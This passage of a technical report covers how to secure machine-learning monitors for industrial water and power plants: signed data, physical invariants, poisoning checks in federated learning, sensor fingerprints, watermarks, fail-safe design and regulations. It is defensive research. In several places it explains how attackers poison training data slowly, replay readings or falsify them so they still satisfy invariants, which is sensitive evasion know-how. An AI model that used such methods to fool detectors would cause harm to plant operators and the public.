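A signature proves that a reading arrived as the signer sent it, but not that the reading is true. A level sensor that sends its reading as an electric current cannot sign it, so the first device that can sign is the controller or a gateway. If an attacker alters the current, that device will sign the false level. In Kravchik and colleagues' tests of slow poisoning, the attacker controlled a sensor, so every poisoned reading would have passed all the checks in this section. Detecting such readings requires comparing them with the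 physical process or with an independent measurement.

A compromised controller can also sign whatever its attacker chooses. At Natanz, Stuxnet replayed recorded values from inside the controller, and an authenticated protocol would have sent those values with valid authentication codes. Remote attestation partly addresses this problem. The controller regularly sends a separate system evidence of what software it is running, and an altered program should show up as a mismatch. After the 2026 attacks on water and energy controllers, US agencies recommended comparing controller programs with known-good versions, and attestation would automate that comparison.

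Attestation adds work for the controller. *AMORT-V1* explains that a controller that reports once a second has to produce a signature every second, even if nothing has changed, and that some quantum-resistant methods also require a write to permanent storage each time. Its design replaces the signature on each report with evidence based on a shared key. The test used five software controllers on Raspberry Pi 5 computers, which are far more powerful than a controller from the 1990s, so it is poor evidence that old equipment could run the design.

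Old controllers pose a further problem even if they can be made to sign messages. NCSC advises treating products that no longer get security updates as untrusted and not using them for security controls. A signature from a maintained gateway therefore deserves more trust than one from an unsupported controller. Where neither can sign messages, CISA suggests monitoring message timing, because if a device suddenly reports too often, something may be impersonating it. This check would miss an attacker who alters genuine messages without changing their timing.

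### The 2025 guidance on AI data

*AI Data Security*, the joint information sheet from May 2025, is the most direct official advice on these tools. Agencies from the US, the UK, Australia and New Zealand wrote it for organisations that use AI in their operations. CISA's release notice, *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released*, includes operators of critical infrastructure among the intended readers. The sheet's ten practices fall into four groups:

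| What they protect | Practices | Fit for a plant with decades-old devices |
|---|---|---|
| Origin and integrity | Reliable sources with a provenance record; hashes; signed revisions | Good, because they run on servers and leave controllers alone |
| Computers and storage | Trusted computing environment; data classification and access controls; certified storage devices | Good for historians and training computers, but rarely possible on old controllers |
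| Secrecy | Encryption; privacy-preserving techniques; secure deletion | Useful for data that leaves the site, otherwise less urgent |
| The whole system | Regular risk assessments | Good, if they include sensors and wiring |

The sheet also covers three areas of risk: the data supply chain, maliciously modified data and drift. Its supply chain advice mainly concerns huge datasets collected from the web, which a process monitor does not use. A plant that buys a ready-made monitor can still follow the sheet's recommendation to require the supplier to certify that the training data contained no known compromised material. The same applies to a language model that summarises alarms, since the model may well have learned from web data.

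Some of the agencies' advice on modified data could mislead plant operators. The agencies suggest adding enough clean data to outnumber a small amount of poisoned data, which would help a detector based on averages but not a nearest-neighbour detector. They also recommend removing statistical outliers before training, which could delete data from plant start-ups.

The sheet's advice on drift is more worrying, because it relies on the speed of a change, which is a poor guide to its cause. According to the sheet, slow changes are more likely to be drift, and abrupt ones are more likely to be an attack. By that rule, Kravchik and colleagues' slow poisoning would be mistaken for drift. Harmless changes can also be abrupt. One of the sheet's examples of drift is a measurement that switches from miles to kilometres.

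The 2026 guidance gives advice on the equipment that produces the data, which the sheet does not. NCSC and its partners want plants to use the secure version of each protocol by default and to justify every exception in writing. CISA and its partners recommend adding gateways where secure protocols cannot be used and replacing insecure equipment as plants buy new components. A small utility could sign its exports and models almost immediately, add gateways during planned maintenance, and require authenticated protocols in its next controllers.

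## Checking data against physics and independent measurements

A tank level reading with a valid signature can still be false, but a false reading often contradicts the flow meters on the same tank. Engineers can check both live readings and training data for these contradictions. If an attacker has made the false readings consistent, engineers need a measurement the attacker has not tampered with, or evidence that a reading is current and comes from the right device.

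### Conservation of mass in a tank

A process invariant is a relation between readings that holds in normal operation. Statistical screening asks whether a record is unusual, whereas an invariant tests whether its readings could physically occur together. The simplest example is conservation of mass. In a straight-sided tank with cross-section A,

A × change in level = (inflow − outflow) × time

Suppose a tank has a cross-section of 1.5 square metres, and its flow meters read 2.5 cubic metres an hour in and 2.0 out. The tank should gain 0.5 cubic metres an hour, or about 0.083 in ten minutes. Over 1.5 square metres, that would raise the level by about 56 mm. If the level reading stays flat, at least one of the three readings is wrong, or water is leaving through an unmetered path, such as a leak.

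The check needs a tolerance because no meter is exact. If each flow meter can be off by 1 percent, the predicted rise could be wrong by about 5 mm, so an unchanged level reading is still clearly suspect. Over five seconds, however, the level should rise by only about 0.5 mm, which sensor noise could easily hide. A longer interval catches smaller discrepancies but delays the alarm.

An attacker who reports a flat level can restore the balance by also reporting an outflow of 2.5. But the extra water would have to flow into the next tank, whose readings would then no longer balance. The attacker must falsify more readings for each metered tank downstream.

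*Gamifying Education and Research on ICS Security* (2017) explains that some invariants apply only in a certain state. A tank's balance always applies, but a pump should produce a certain flow only while it is running. For security exercises on SWaT, researchers added checks for such invariants to each controller's program, which ran them in every control cycle. The checks therefore used readings that had not yet crossed the network to the SCADA software. An attacker who can rewrite a controller's program, as in the 2026 attacks, could also delete the checks. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Attack Detection at a Hackfest* (2018) describes a version that also ran in the communication network, outside the controllers.

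### Rules from design documents

Engineers can derive invariants from a plant's drawings. For example, a drawing may show that a pump should run when its own tank is full, another tank is low and a certain valve is open. Feng, Palleti and colleagues (2019), in *A Systematic Framework to Generate Invariants for Anomaly Detection*, call this work costly and error-prone. Their own example contains an error. The text correctly says the inlet valve should be open when the tank is low, but the printed rule has it open when the tank is high.

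Design drawings also omit measurement noise. One design rule for WADI required a valve to be closed whenever a level reading was below 60, and it caused 55 false flags. A rule learned from recorded data set the limit at 59.04 and caused none.

Language models can help find physical relations in a system's documents. *INVARLLM* (Abshari, Shi and colleagues, 2024) used five models to propose relations from the documents for SWaT and WADI, which produced 80 different relations for SWaT and 74 for WADI. A statistical test on recorded data left 38 for SWaT and 12 for WADI. The test is imperfect. One relation it accepted makes a chemical reading proportional to a flow, which looks more like a coincidence in the recording than a law of physics.

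The detector refits each relation to a moving window of at least ten minutes and raises an alarm when the fit suddenly gets worse. Slow drift changes the fitted numbers without making the fit worse, so it causes few false alarms. The detector raised alarms during 29 of 36 SWaT attacks and 13 of 15 WADI attacks, and every alarm period overlapped an attack. The SWaT result is much worse when scored by individual readings. The detector flagged only 22 percent of attack readings, and only 43 percent of the readings it flagged belonged to attacks, mainly because alarms continued after an attack had ended.

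During the longest SWaT attack, which lasted about ten hours, the alarms stopped once the window contained only attack data. The relation then fitted the new readings as well as it had the old ones. A slow enough attack could probably pass as drift for the same reason.

### Rules mined from recorded data

Feng and colleagues instead had software search recordings of normal operation for rules that always held. The software used the first five days of SWaT data to find the rules and the next two to limit false alarms. The table compares the results with those of the 38 rules available from SWaT's design.

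| Rules | Number | Attack readings flagged | Normal readings flagged | Attacks counted as detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the design | 38 | 76% | 0.51% | 18 of 36 |
| Mined, strict limit on false alarms | 5,805 | 71% | 0.03% | 19 of 36 |
| Mined, looser limit | 17,737 | 79% | 0.12% | 33 of 36 |

Mining finds relations that an engineer would be unlikely to write down. About 65 percent of the mined SWaT rules link stages that are not next to each other. In WADI, one mined rule was that whenever a certain pump was off, two others were also off. It flagged 95 percent of the readings in an attack that no design rule could detect.

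The last column of the table uses a lenient standard, counting an attack as detected if the rules flag a larger share of its readings than of normal readings. In the bottom row, one flagged reading is enough for any attack shorter than about 14 minutes. A 2026 audit cited by Nijsse and colleagues found that mined invariants flagged only 13 to 16 of the 36 attacks. The invariants missed attacks that affected stages without meters or changed readings by less than the normal noise.

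Mining rules from recorded data also makes the monitor depend on clean training data again. Feng and colleagues assume that the recording contains no attacks, and suggest disconnecting the plant from the office network during the recording. Each rule must hold in every record, so a single false record can eliminate a rule. If the data show the pump on and the flow at zero just once in five days, the software will not learn that a running pump produces flow.

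Nijsse and colleagues' software can handle a few bad records in the data it uses to set tolerances. It sets the tolerance for each invariant at 1.5 times the 99.9th percentile of the discrepancies in a separate stretch of clean data. For SWaT, that stretch contains about 14,200 records taken five seconds apart, so little more than a minute of attack data could widen the tolerance.

A recording that leaves out normal states causes the opposite problem, false alarms. Woo and colleagues' detector learns separate normal ranges for each combination of actuator positions and marks as ambiguous any state it cannot reliably match to one of them. This is safer than guessing, but someone has to examine the ambiguous cases.

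An engineer can read mined invariants, unlike an autoencoder's weights, and compare them with the plant's drawings. This might take a morning for nine invariants, but checking 17,737 this way is impractical.

### A shared monitor for several plants

A small utility may have too little data to train a good monitor, and its readings may be too sensitive to share. Federated learning lets several plants train one monitor without pooling their data. A coordinator sends every plant the same model. Each plant trains its copy on its own readings and returns only the changes to the model's weights, called an update. The coordinator combines the updates into a new shared model and repeats the cycle.

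The coordinator never sees the plants' readings, so a compromised plant can train on attack data as if it were normal and spread the damage to every other plant through the shared model. In September 2026, Nijsse and colleagues proposed accepting a plant's update only if the plant shows that its training data obeys process invariants, which are physical relationships that hold during normal operation. They mined two kinds of invariant, one for the flow through each running pump or open valve and one for the mass balance of each tank. The coordinator rejects a batch of data if more than 1 percent of its records break an invariant.

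To simulate a group of plants, the researchers cut the normal SWaT recording into ten consecutive parts of about six and a half hours each and treated each part as a separate plant. Three of the ten plants were malicious. They did the same with WADI, and with BATADAL using five parts.

The check rejected none of the 25 honest batches. In the worst of them, 0.51 percent of records broke an invariant, so a limit of 0.5 percent would have rejected it. With only 25 batches, the true rejection rate for honest batches could be as high as 11 percent. The test was also easier than real use because all the simulated plants in a group had the same tanks and pumps. Plants with different designs would each need their own invariants.

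The check also rejected every SWaT and BATADAL batch in which the attackers had shifted pump states in time or scaled the flows. On WADI, it accepted 23.5 percent of the batches with scaled flows. Mining had found no reliable tank balance there, because much of the water that consumers draw is unmetered. Batches made of genuine segments in the wrong order passed on every dataset, because each segment is physically consistent.

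Nijsse and colleagues then tested which of the recorded attacks the invariants could detect. They counted an attack as detected if more than 1 percent of its records broke an invariant.

| Invariants | Attacks detected | Share of all attack records in those attacks | Normal records that broke an invariant |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT, five | 12 of 35 | 10% | 0.21% |
| SWaT, nine | 20 of 35 | 82% | 0.36% |
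| WADI, seven | 3 of 14 | 20% | 0.14% |

The larger SWaT set, with nine invariants, adds balances that link several stages. Nijsse and colleagues obtained it by loosening the mining criteria after the smaller set of five had missed the ten-hour attack, so the larger set's result is partly fitted to this recording. That one attack also accounts for most of the increase from 10 to 82 percent.

### How much poisoning the check prevented

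In the replay poisoning test, the malicious plants inserted recorded attacks into a quarter of their data to teach the monitor to accept those attacks. When the coordinator simply averaged the updates, recall on the chosen attacks fell by 11.7 percentage points in the runs where the poisoning did measurable harm. Overall F1 stayed at about 0.77, so an operator who looked only at F1 would not have noticed the drop in recall.

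With nine invariants, the check recovered 78 percent of the lost recall, averaged over five ways of combining updates (95 percent confidence interval 57 to 97). Much of the improvement came from limiting what the attackers could submit. They knew the invariants and adjusted their false readings to satisfy them, which made the readings less like the real attacks and by itself removed 55 percent of the damage. The rest of the improvement came from the check rejecting 22 of the 60 adjusted batches. With only five invariants, rejecting batches added no significant benefit.

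Some of the adjusted data was crude. In one batch, a flow meter read −62 cubic metres an hour, which a simple range limit would have caught. An attacker who kept the adjusted data within such limits might do better, and Nijsse and colleagues leave open how well a fully optimised attack would work.

The recovered recall was also low in absolute terms. Across all 20 runs that used simple averaging, a monitor trained only by the honest plants caught a mean of about 20 percent of the readings from the chosen attacks. Poisoning reduced this to 13 percent, and the check brought it back to 19 percent.

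The check cannot stop a plant that trains on genuine data and then tampers with the update. Methods that compare updates can miss fabricated data instead. Four of the seven that the researchers tested accepted 73 to 100 percent of updates trained on such data, so a coordinator needs both the check and a comparison method. FLTrust, the best of the seven, compares each update with one trained on a small trusted dataset. It kept the loss of recall to 2 points or less under both kinds of attack, but it requires the coordinator to have clean data of its own.

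### Proving that data is plausible without revealing it

If plants had to send their readings to the coordinator for checking, they would lose the privacy that federated learning gives them. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this. It lets a plant prove a statement about its data without revealing the data, in four steps:

1. The plant sends the coordinator a hash of a batch of 1,024 records, which commits it to those records.
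2. The coordinator picks 32 of the records at random.
3. The plant's software computes a short proof that these 32 belong to the committed batch and that at most one of them breaks an invariant.
4. The coordinator checks the proof and learns whether the batch passed, but none of the readings.

The plant cannot swap the records after it learns the coordinator's choice, because the new records would not match the hash. Computing a proof took 12 seconds on an ordinary computer, and checking it took 0.3 seconds.

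Honest batches passed 98.5 percent of the time. Batches with replayed attacks, in which about 23 percent of records broke an invariant, failed 99.8 percent of the time. Sampling is much less likely to catch smaller amounts of bad data. If 5 percent of the records break an invariant, five times the limit, the batch still passes about 52 percent of the time. The coordinator could sample more records, but the proof would then take longer.

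The proof also does not verify how the plant trained its model. A plant could commit an honest batch, pass the check and train on a poisoned one. The recovery of 78 percent therefore assumes that every plant trains on the data it committed. Proving the whole training process would remove this assumption, but it still takes far too much computation. Nijsse and colleagues suggest that the coordinator could instead repeat the training in a few rounds on data that the plant reveals, which gives up some privacy.

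The method suits processes where meters track the movement of water. On HAI, where the software had found few usable relations, the check accepted every batch. Nijsse and colleagues have not extended the method to power grids, where attackers can satisfy the known equations anyway. They also left SWaT's drifting chemical sensors out of the invariants, so a plant could submit false dosing data without violating any invariant.

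### A second sensor on separate wiring

An attacker who controls every reading in an invariant can falsify them so that they still satisfy it. A second sensor for the tank's level helps if the attacker would have to compromise it separately, so it should have its own cable to its own recorder. Preferably, it should also work on a different principle. For example, one sensor could measure pressure at the bottom of the tank and the other the echo from the surface, so that foam does not distort both readings. If each sensor is accurate to 5 mm, a difference of more than 10 mm means that at least one is wrong. A third sensor, or a worker with a measuring stick, can show which.

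Measurements of how much separate wiring helps against attacks are hard to find. The nearest evidence comes from different sensors observing the same event. Ahmed, Prakash and colleagues (2024), in *Time Constant*, examined what happens when the inlet valve on SWaT's first tank opens. The flow meter shows the inflow building up, and the level sensor shows the water stop falling and start to rise. The two sensors gave the same delay, so falsifying only one would leave a mismatch.

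Redundancy fails when sensors share a weak point. Both of these readings pass through the same controller, where an attacker could falsify them together, as Stuxnet did at Natanz. In Erba and colleagues' tests on BATADAL, replaying the readings from just one controller sharply lowered the detector's recall. A plant that can afford only a few extra sensors would benefit most from connecting them to a separate recorder, starting with those on the tanks that would do the most harm if they overflowed or ran dry.

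### Noise and timing as fingerprints

Two sensors of the same model produce slightly different noise because of small differences in manufacturing. Software can learn each sensor's noise pattern, or fingerprint, and use it to check which device a reading came from. *NoiSense* (2017) describes a classifier that does this with features such as the size and frequency of the noise. It reports that the fingerprints were stable over time in tests of 44 sensors, 21 of them in working water testbeds.

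*Challenges and Opportunities in CPS Security* (2020) reports that even ten ultrasonic level sensors of the same model, mounted on one tank, could be told apart by their noise. The analysis used blocks of 300 readings, which would take five minutes to collect at one reading per second. Frequent checks require a very low error rate. If a plant checked 44 sensors every five minutes and 0.1 percent of the checks were wrong, it would get about 13 false alarms a day.

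A noise fingerprint should expose constant values and many computed ones, because they lack the sensor's noise. It does not expose a replay, which contains the genuine noise. An attacker who subtracts 200 mm from the live signal also leaves the noise unchanged, though the tank's balance would reveal the sudden drop. If the historian rounds or smooths its values, the noise may be gone before a monitor can check it.

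Actuators can also be fingerprinted by their timing. A motorised valve takes a characteristic time to open, and the flow then takes time to reach its full rate. Ahmed and colleagues measure this combined delay with a flow or level sensor rather than the valve's own report, which an attacker could falsify. In tests on recorded data and on the running SWaT plant, the delay distinguished individual actuators and showed whether they were opening or closing.

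These timings change with wear, so a monitor using an old fingerprint would misidentify SWaT's slowing inlet valve as a different valve. Ahmed and colleagues' design therefore keeps updating its fingerprints with new data. As with any monitor that retrains automatically, this could let an attacker change the fingerprints gradually.

### Watermarks in control commands

Replayed readings pass fingerprint checks because they are genuine readings from an earlier time. Physical watermarking, which Mo and Sinopoli introduced in *Secure control against replay attacks* (2009), tests whether readings are current. The controller adds small random changes to its commands, and a detector checks whether the readings respond to them. A recording contains responses to earlier changes, so it does not match the current ones.

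Suppose a controller raises or lowers a pump's speed by 1 percent each minute, choosing at random. The true flow follows every change. If an attacker replays old flow readings, they have a 50 percent chance of matching each change and about one chance in a million of matching 20 in a row. Real readings are noisy, so a detector has to allow some mismatches and may need more time.

Larger changes are easier to detect but disturb the process more. *An On-line Design of Physical Watermarks* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2018) shows how to calculate the best compromise. The calculation requires a model of the process, which many plants do not have. *An Online Approach to Physical Watermark Design* (Liu, Mo and colleagues, 2019) shows how to estimate the model while the process runs, and proves that the watermark approaches the optimal one as data accumulates. *Physical Watermarking for Replay Attack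 Detection in Continuous-time Systems* (2021) extends the method to processes that change continuously between the controller's digital commands.

*Security of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) reports a test on a small SCADA system in which the detector caught a replay attack only when the system used a watermark. But when a more capable attacker estimated how the process responds to commands, the detector's score stayed below the alarm threshold most of the time. Changing the watermark's statistical pattern during operation improved detection only slightly.

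Many plant operators would object to random changes in pump speed. Ahmed and colleagues instead delay the command to a valve by a random time, and the delay should then appear in the flow and level readings. This has little effect on the process. If the inlet valve on the tank with an outflow of 2.0 cubic metres an hour opened five seconds late, the level would fall less than 2 mm further than usual. However, the delay tests the readings only when the valve moves, so if a tank fills once an hour, the valve's opening time can be checked only once an hour. Ahmed and colleagues also assume that the attacker cannot react quickly enough to imitate the delay and does not sample the signals faster than the defender.

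A watermark shows that a reading responds to current commands, but a falsified reading can respond to them too. An attacker can subtract a slowly growing amount from the live level reading, and the altered reading will still respond to the watermark. Malicious code inside the controller, like Stuxnet's, could also read the watermark before sending the command and add the expected response to a recording. A level sensor with its own wiring and recorder would still show the true level.

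## Requirements for safety-critical deployment

Even a monitor that uses signed data and a second sensor will sometimes miss an attack or raise a false alarm. A plant can tolerate these errors if they don't lead directly to a dangerous action and if another device still prevents accidents such as a tank overflowing. Official guidance now recommends such arrangements, but the binding rules apply only to some monitors and some plants.

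### Advisory and automatic monitors

An advisory monitor raises an alarm and leaves the response to an operator, while an automatic monitor acts by itself, such as by closing a valve.

| Error | Advisory monitor | Automatic monitor |
|---|---|---|
| It misses an attack | Operators get no warning from it, but other alarms still work | It takes no action, and staff who rely on it may not be watching |
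| It raises a false alarm | Someone makes an unnecessary check | The process changes or stops for no reason |
| An attacker sets off the alarm | Someone looks for a fault that isn't there | The attacker can trigger the action at will |

CISA and its eight partner agencies warn in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* that when AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators notice them. They advise limiting such control unless a person is involved. For example, if a tank fills at 1 mm per second and overflows at 1,100 mm, a monitor that wrongly reopened the inlet at 800 mm would cause a spill in five minutes.

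Some responses are safe enough to automate. A monitor could start recording network traffic in full detail, or block remote changes to controller programs for an hour. Neither affects the water, although the block might delay a legitimate repair. If a monitor must control equipment, engineers can limit it to one direction, for example by letting it close a tank's inlet but never open it. Even that carries a risk, because the tank will eventually run dry if the inlet stays closed.

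### A shutdown system that works without the monitor

Plants with dangerous processes usually have a safety instrumented system, a separate set of sensors, logic and valves that brings the process to a safe state when a reading passes a limit. For the tank, a float switch at 1,000 mm could cut power to a second inlet valve, which a spring would then close. The switch has no program for an intruder to change, so it would still work after an attack like the one in 2026 that disabled a controller's shutdown logic.

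Engineers rate safety systems by how often they fail when needed. In IEC 61511, the international standard for process plants, the lowest grade allows a system to fail at most one in ten times it is needed. Abshari and colleagues' detector raised no alarm in 7 of 36 SWaT attacks, or 19 percent. A real attacker would also pick attacks that the detector misses, whereas equipment faults mostly occur at random.

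If a monitor misses 19 percent of overflow attacks and the float switch fails once in 100 demands, both fail in about 0.2 percent of attacks. This holds only if their failures are independent. If the shutdown system reads the same level sensor as the monitor, one false signal defeats both. The monitor should also have no connection that would let it, or an attacker who controls it, disable the switch.

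A float switch protects only against unsafe liquid levels. Chemical dosing needs its own limit, such as a pump too small to deliver a harmful amount.

### When data is missing or suspect

A monitor that can report only "normal" or "alarm" has no way to signal that it cannot judge. If its data stops or the last value keeps repeating, it may stay silent while the tank drains. It therefore needs a third output, with a response that engineers have chosen in advance. For the tank, the plan might look like this:

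| Condition | Status | Response |
|---|---|---|
| No new record for 10 seconds | Unable to judge | Tell the operator and rely on fixed alarms |
| Exactly the same level for a minute, despite normal sensor noise | Unable to judge | Read the level at the tank |
| Two level sensors differ by more than 10 mm | Suspect data | Read the level at the tank and keep both sensors' data out of training |
| More false alarms than the plant's limit | Out of service | Use fixed alarms until engineers find the cause |

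CISA and its partners advise operators to set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems and to make sure that any process using AI can revert to ordinary automation or manual control. This advice works only if operators keep the older systems, such as a plant's fixed alarms, after installing a machine-learning monitor.

Stopping a process can be unsafe. If a water utility stops its pumps, the pipes may lose pressure, as happened at some utilities in July 2026. Engineers have to decide for each process which state is safe and for how long. If a town's storage tanks hold six hours of supply, staff have at most six hours to find out whether a shutdown was necessary.

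### Confirming an alarm at the equipment

An operator who uses the control-room screen to check an alarm may be looking at data that an attacker falsified. The check should use a reading that does not pass through the suspect controller, such as one from a sight glass on the tank, a mechanical pressure gauge or a measuring stick. CISA and its partners recommend training staff to compare AI output with alternative sensors, including human senses.

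If a tank's level is already at 800 mm and rising 1 mm per second, a worker who is 20 minutes away will arrive 15 minutes after the overflow begins. Many small utilities have nobody on site at night, so they need a float switch more than a large plant does.

Staff also need practice working without the AI. The nine agencies warn that relying heavily on AI can erode the manual skills needed when it fails. A utility could run one shift a month without the monitor, which would also test whether the fixed alarms still work.

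### When automatic action is worth the risk

Let p be the probability that an alarm is real, L the loss that automatic action would prevent, and C the cost of acting on a false alarm. Automatic action pays off on average only if

pL > (1 − p)C, or L / C > (1 − p) / p

If only one alarm in 730 is real, as in the earlier example of a plant under attack for one hour a year, L must exceed 729 times C. If a false shutdown costs $5,000, the action would have to prevent more than about $3.6 million in damage that operators could not have prevented. If one alarm in ten were real, the threshold would be $45,000.

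CISA and its partners ask operators to know how a system's false positives compare with the base rate of true ones, which they need to estimate p. But an average can be misleading, because an attacker who can cause false alarms will time them for when a shutdown would do the most harm, and because a wrong action that could injure someone is hard to justify by money saved elsewhere. For most plants, these risks favour a monitor that only advises operators, alongside simple devices that act on fixed limits.

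### The December 2025 principles

Nine agencies from seven countries published the *Principles* on December 3, 2025. For each principle, the table lists the advice that matters most for a monitor.

| Principle | Advice |
|---|---|
| Understand AI | Learn how AI systems fail, keep manual skills, and agree with suppliers on who is responsible for what |
| Consider AI use in the OT domain | Check whether an established tool would do, control who can access plant data, and find out how to switch off a product's AI features |
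| Establish governance and assurance | Assign responsibilities, test away from the working plant first, and audit regularly |
| Embed oversight and failsafes | Log inputs and outputs, involve people in critical decisions, and plan how to bypass a failed system |

CISA and its partners note that good sensor readings are hard to collect across a widely spread plant, and that rare safety-related events are hard to capture at all. Gathering the data in one place also creates a target, because an attacker could use it to plan a more damaging attack. CISA and its partners prefer to push data out of the plant to a separate AI system, so that the AI has no persistent connection into the plant. NSA (2025) lists this design among the main mitigations, along with using AI only where its benefits clearly outweigh its risks.

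The advice on drift is less complete. The agencies warn that changes in a production process can make a model less accurate, and recommend watching for drift and continuously updating models with new plant data. They mention poisoning in the same passage but do not explain how to tell genuine drift from an attacker's slow changes. An operator who followed this advice without first holding back and checking the new data could give an attacker the access that the attack in Kravchik and colleagues' experiments requires.

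The oversight advice is more practical, covering an inventory of AI components, logs that identify which decisions came from AI, and regular attempts by testers to break the system. But the agencies set no minimum detection rate. Their fictional example, a system that predicts generator failures, has a target of 25 percent less downtime, but its false alarms need only be "rare".

All actions under the document are voluntary. It recommends testing for manipulation but does not require suppliers or operators to share the results with anyone.

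### NIST's planned profile

More specific US guidance is still at an early stage. In *Concept Note*, Sheh and Stanley (2026) announced on April 7 that NIST would develop a profile on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure. A profile applies NIST's general, voluntary AI Risk Management Framework to a particular field. One example is a plant-monitoring system that can withstand adversarial input and that operators watch for changes beyond the conditions in which it was verified. They also plan to cover fail-safe operation, gradual rather than sudden loss of performance, and robustness against attack at every stage of a system's life.

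These are the right subjects, but the note contains no tests or pass marks. NIST does not appear to have published a draft of the profile since, and its page for the *Information Technology Laboratory (ITL) SI Program*, last updated on September 30, does not mention one. NIST is changing its terminology from "artificial intelligence" to "super intelligence" under an executive order, so a draft may appear under a different name.

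In September, NIST released a draft revision of its OT security guide with expanded advice on network monitoring. In November, the draft *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026) set out common terms for attacks such as poisoning and evasion, meant to inform later standards. A utility could use those terms in a contract now, for example by asking a supplier to report results for each kind of attack.

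### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is binding law, but its main data and robustness requirements apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI intended as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, or in the operation of road traffic or critical digital infrastructure.

Article 10 of the Act requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative, and as complete and error-free as possible for the system's purpose. The data must also reflect the setting in which the system will operate, so a developer would find it hard to justify training a monitor only on another plant's readings. Developers must examine where the data came from, how they labelled and cleaned it, and what is missing.

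Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Developers must state the system's accuracy in its instructions and make the system as resilient as possible to errors and faults, possibly with a backup or fail-safe plan. Where appropriate, they must also protect it against poisoned training data and against inputs designed to cause mistakes. For a tank monitor, these two protections cover the slow poisoning and concealment attacks that researchers have demonstrated.

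The Act requires evidence that a system resists bad data, because the technical documentation must include signed test reports and describe the cybersecurity measures. But it sets no pass mark, and for critical infrastructure the developer assesses its own compliance. Most duties fall on the developer, which can be the utility if it builds its own monitor. A utility that buys a monitor has lighter duties, such as ensuring that any input data it controls is relevant and representative.

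Many security monitors will fall outside these requirements. Recital 55, in the Act's preamble, excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity from the safety components of critical infrastructure. It lists systems that monitor water pressure as an example of a safety component. An autoencoder sold only to detect intruders would therefore probably be exempt, but it would probably be high-risk if it were also sold to warn of dangerous pressure. This is odd, because the exempt product is meant to detect intruders, who might poison its training data or feed it deceptive inputs.

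The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), published in May, are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The guidelines keep the exclusion for the critical-infrastructure category, according to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald. But the Act has a second route to high-risk status, for AI in products that already need a third-party safety assessment. Open Legal Blog Archive's *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (2026) notes that this route may cover cybersecurity AI.

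The guidelines also predate the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which in July clarified the legal definition of a safety component, partly to keep it from covering too much. AI used solely for convenience or better performance does not count, for example, but a component still counts if its failure endangers people's health and safety or property. A monitor that can close valves fits that description better than an advisory monitor backed up by a float switch, so a plant's design may affect the monitor's legal status as well as its safety.

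The same regulation postponed the high-risk requirements, which were due to apply from August 2, 2026:

| Type of high-risk system | Date of application |
|---|---|
| Critical infrastructure and the Act's other listed uses | December 2, 2027 |
| AI in regulated products | August 2, 2028 |
| Systems already in use before those dates | Only after a significant change in design |
| Systems intended for public authorities | August 2, 2030 at the latest, even if already in use |

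No monitor has to meet Articles 10 and 15 yet, and one installed before the deadline may never have to, provided its design does not change significantly. It is unclear whether retraining on new data would count as such a change. If it did, some operators might put off retraining a monitor that needs it.

### The US grid standard CIP-015

CIP-015-1, a mandatory standard for the North American power grid, requires grid companies to monitor traffic inside their protected control networks, where an intruder who has got past the firewall might otherwise go unnoticed. NERC, which writes the grid's reliability standards, developed it, and the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approved it in June 2025.

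It applies to the owners and operators of computer systems that NERC rates as high-impact, and of medium-impact ones that are reachable from outside their protected network. It does not cover low-impact grid systems, or water utilities. The companies have to:

- collect data on connections, devices and communications, with a risk-based reason for where they collect it
- use at least one method to detect anomalous activity
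- evaluate each anomaly to decide whether to act on it
- keep the data on anomalies at least until they have finished dealing with them
- protect the monitoring data from unauthorised deletion or modification.

Control centres must comply by October 1, 2028, and the other medium-impact sites by October 1, 2030. FERC also ordered NERC to extend the standard to certain access-control and monitoring systems outside the protected networks.

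Protecting collected data is useful for machine learning because the traffic may later be used for training. But this protection starts only after collection, so it does not correct a message that was false when the monitor recorded it. Companies may also delete normal traffic, which engineers would need if they later wanted to check what a detector had learned from.

CIP-015-1 requires a company to show that it has documented and carried out its monitoring process, but not that the process would catch a particular attack. It does not require machine learning or evidence that a detector resists poisoned or falsified data. It covers network traffic, not readings from the physical process. A company could comply fully with a monitor like the one Hoque and colleagues tested, which detected only 11 percent of attacks that changed the values in ordinary messages.

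### The case against heavy requirements

Strict rules cost small utilities the most per customer. A $60,000 assessment would cost 60 cents per customer for a utility with 100,000 customers, but $60 for one with 1,000. The smaller utility might get more protection by spending that money on taking its controllers off the internet, which would have stopped many of the attacks of July 2026 without any machine learning. This is consistent with the nine agencies' advice to consider established tools first.

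The European Union set requirements in its AI Act before the technical standards for meeting them were ready. It says the late standards are partly why the burden was heavier than expected, and it postponed the requirements because applying them on time risked a significant increase in costs. It also let somewhat larger companies use the simplified documentation that the Act already allowed for small and medium-sized ones.

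Delaying the adoption of AI-based defences also carries risk. *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, a November 2026 industry report from the OT Cyber Coalition, argues that attackers are using AI to target industrial controllers faster than traditional defences can keep up. The report, based on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants, recommends helping plants adopt AI-based defences. Some of the coalition's members sell OT security products and so have an interest in faster adoption, but the attacks of 2026 support its concern about exposed controllers.

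By contrast, *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) warns that US infrastructure is adopting AI faster than it can guard against the risks. This concern is strongest where a plant depends on AI to keep operating. An advisory monitor that adds to existing alarms creates much less of that dependence, so a plant can reasonably install one before its reliability is fully proven. The plant could then have useful, if imperfect, monitoring during the 18 months without a false alarm that would support Ahmed and colleagues' standard.

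Before a monitor triggers an action or replaces an existing alarm, the plant should have much stronger evidence, including results from tests with poisoned training data, falsified live readings and missing data. It also needs a shutdown system that the monitor cannot affect. Suppliers could spread some of the cost across their customers by testing each design once, but each plant would still have to test its own training data and threshold.
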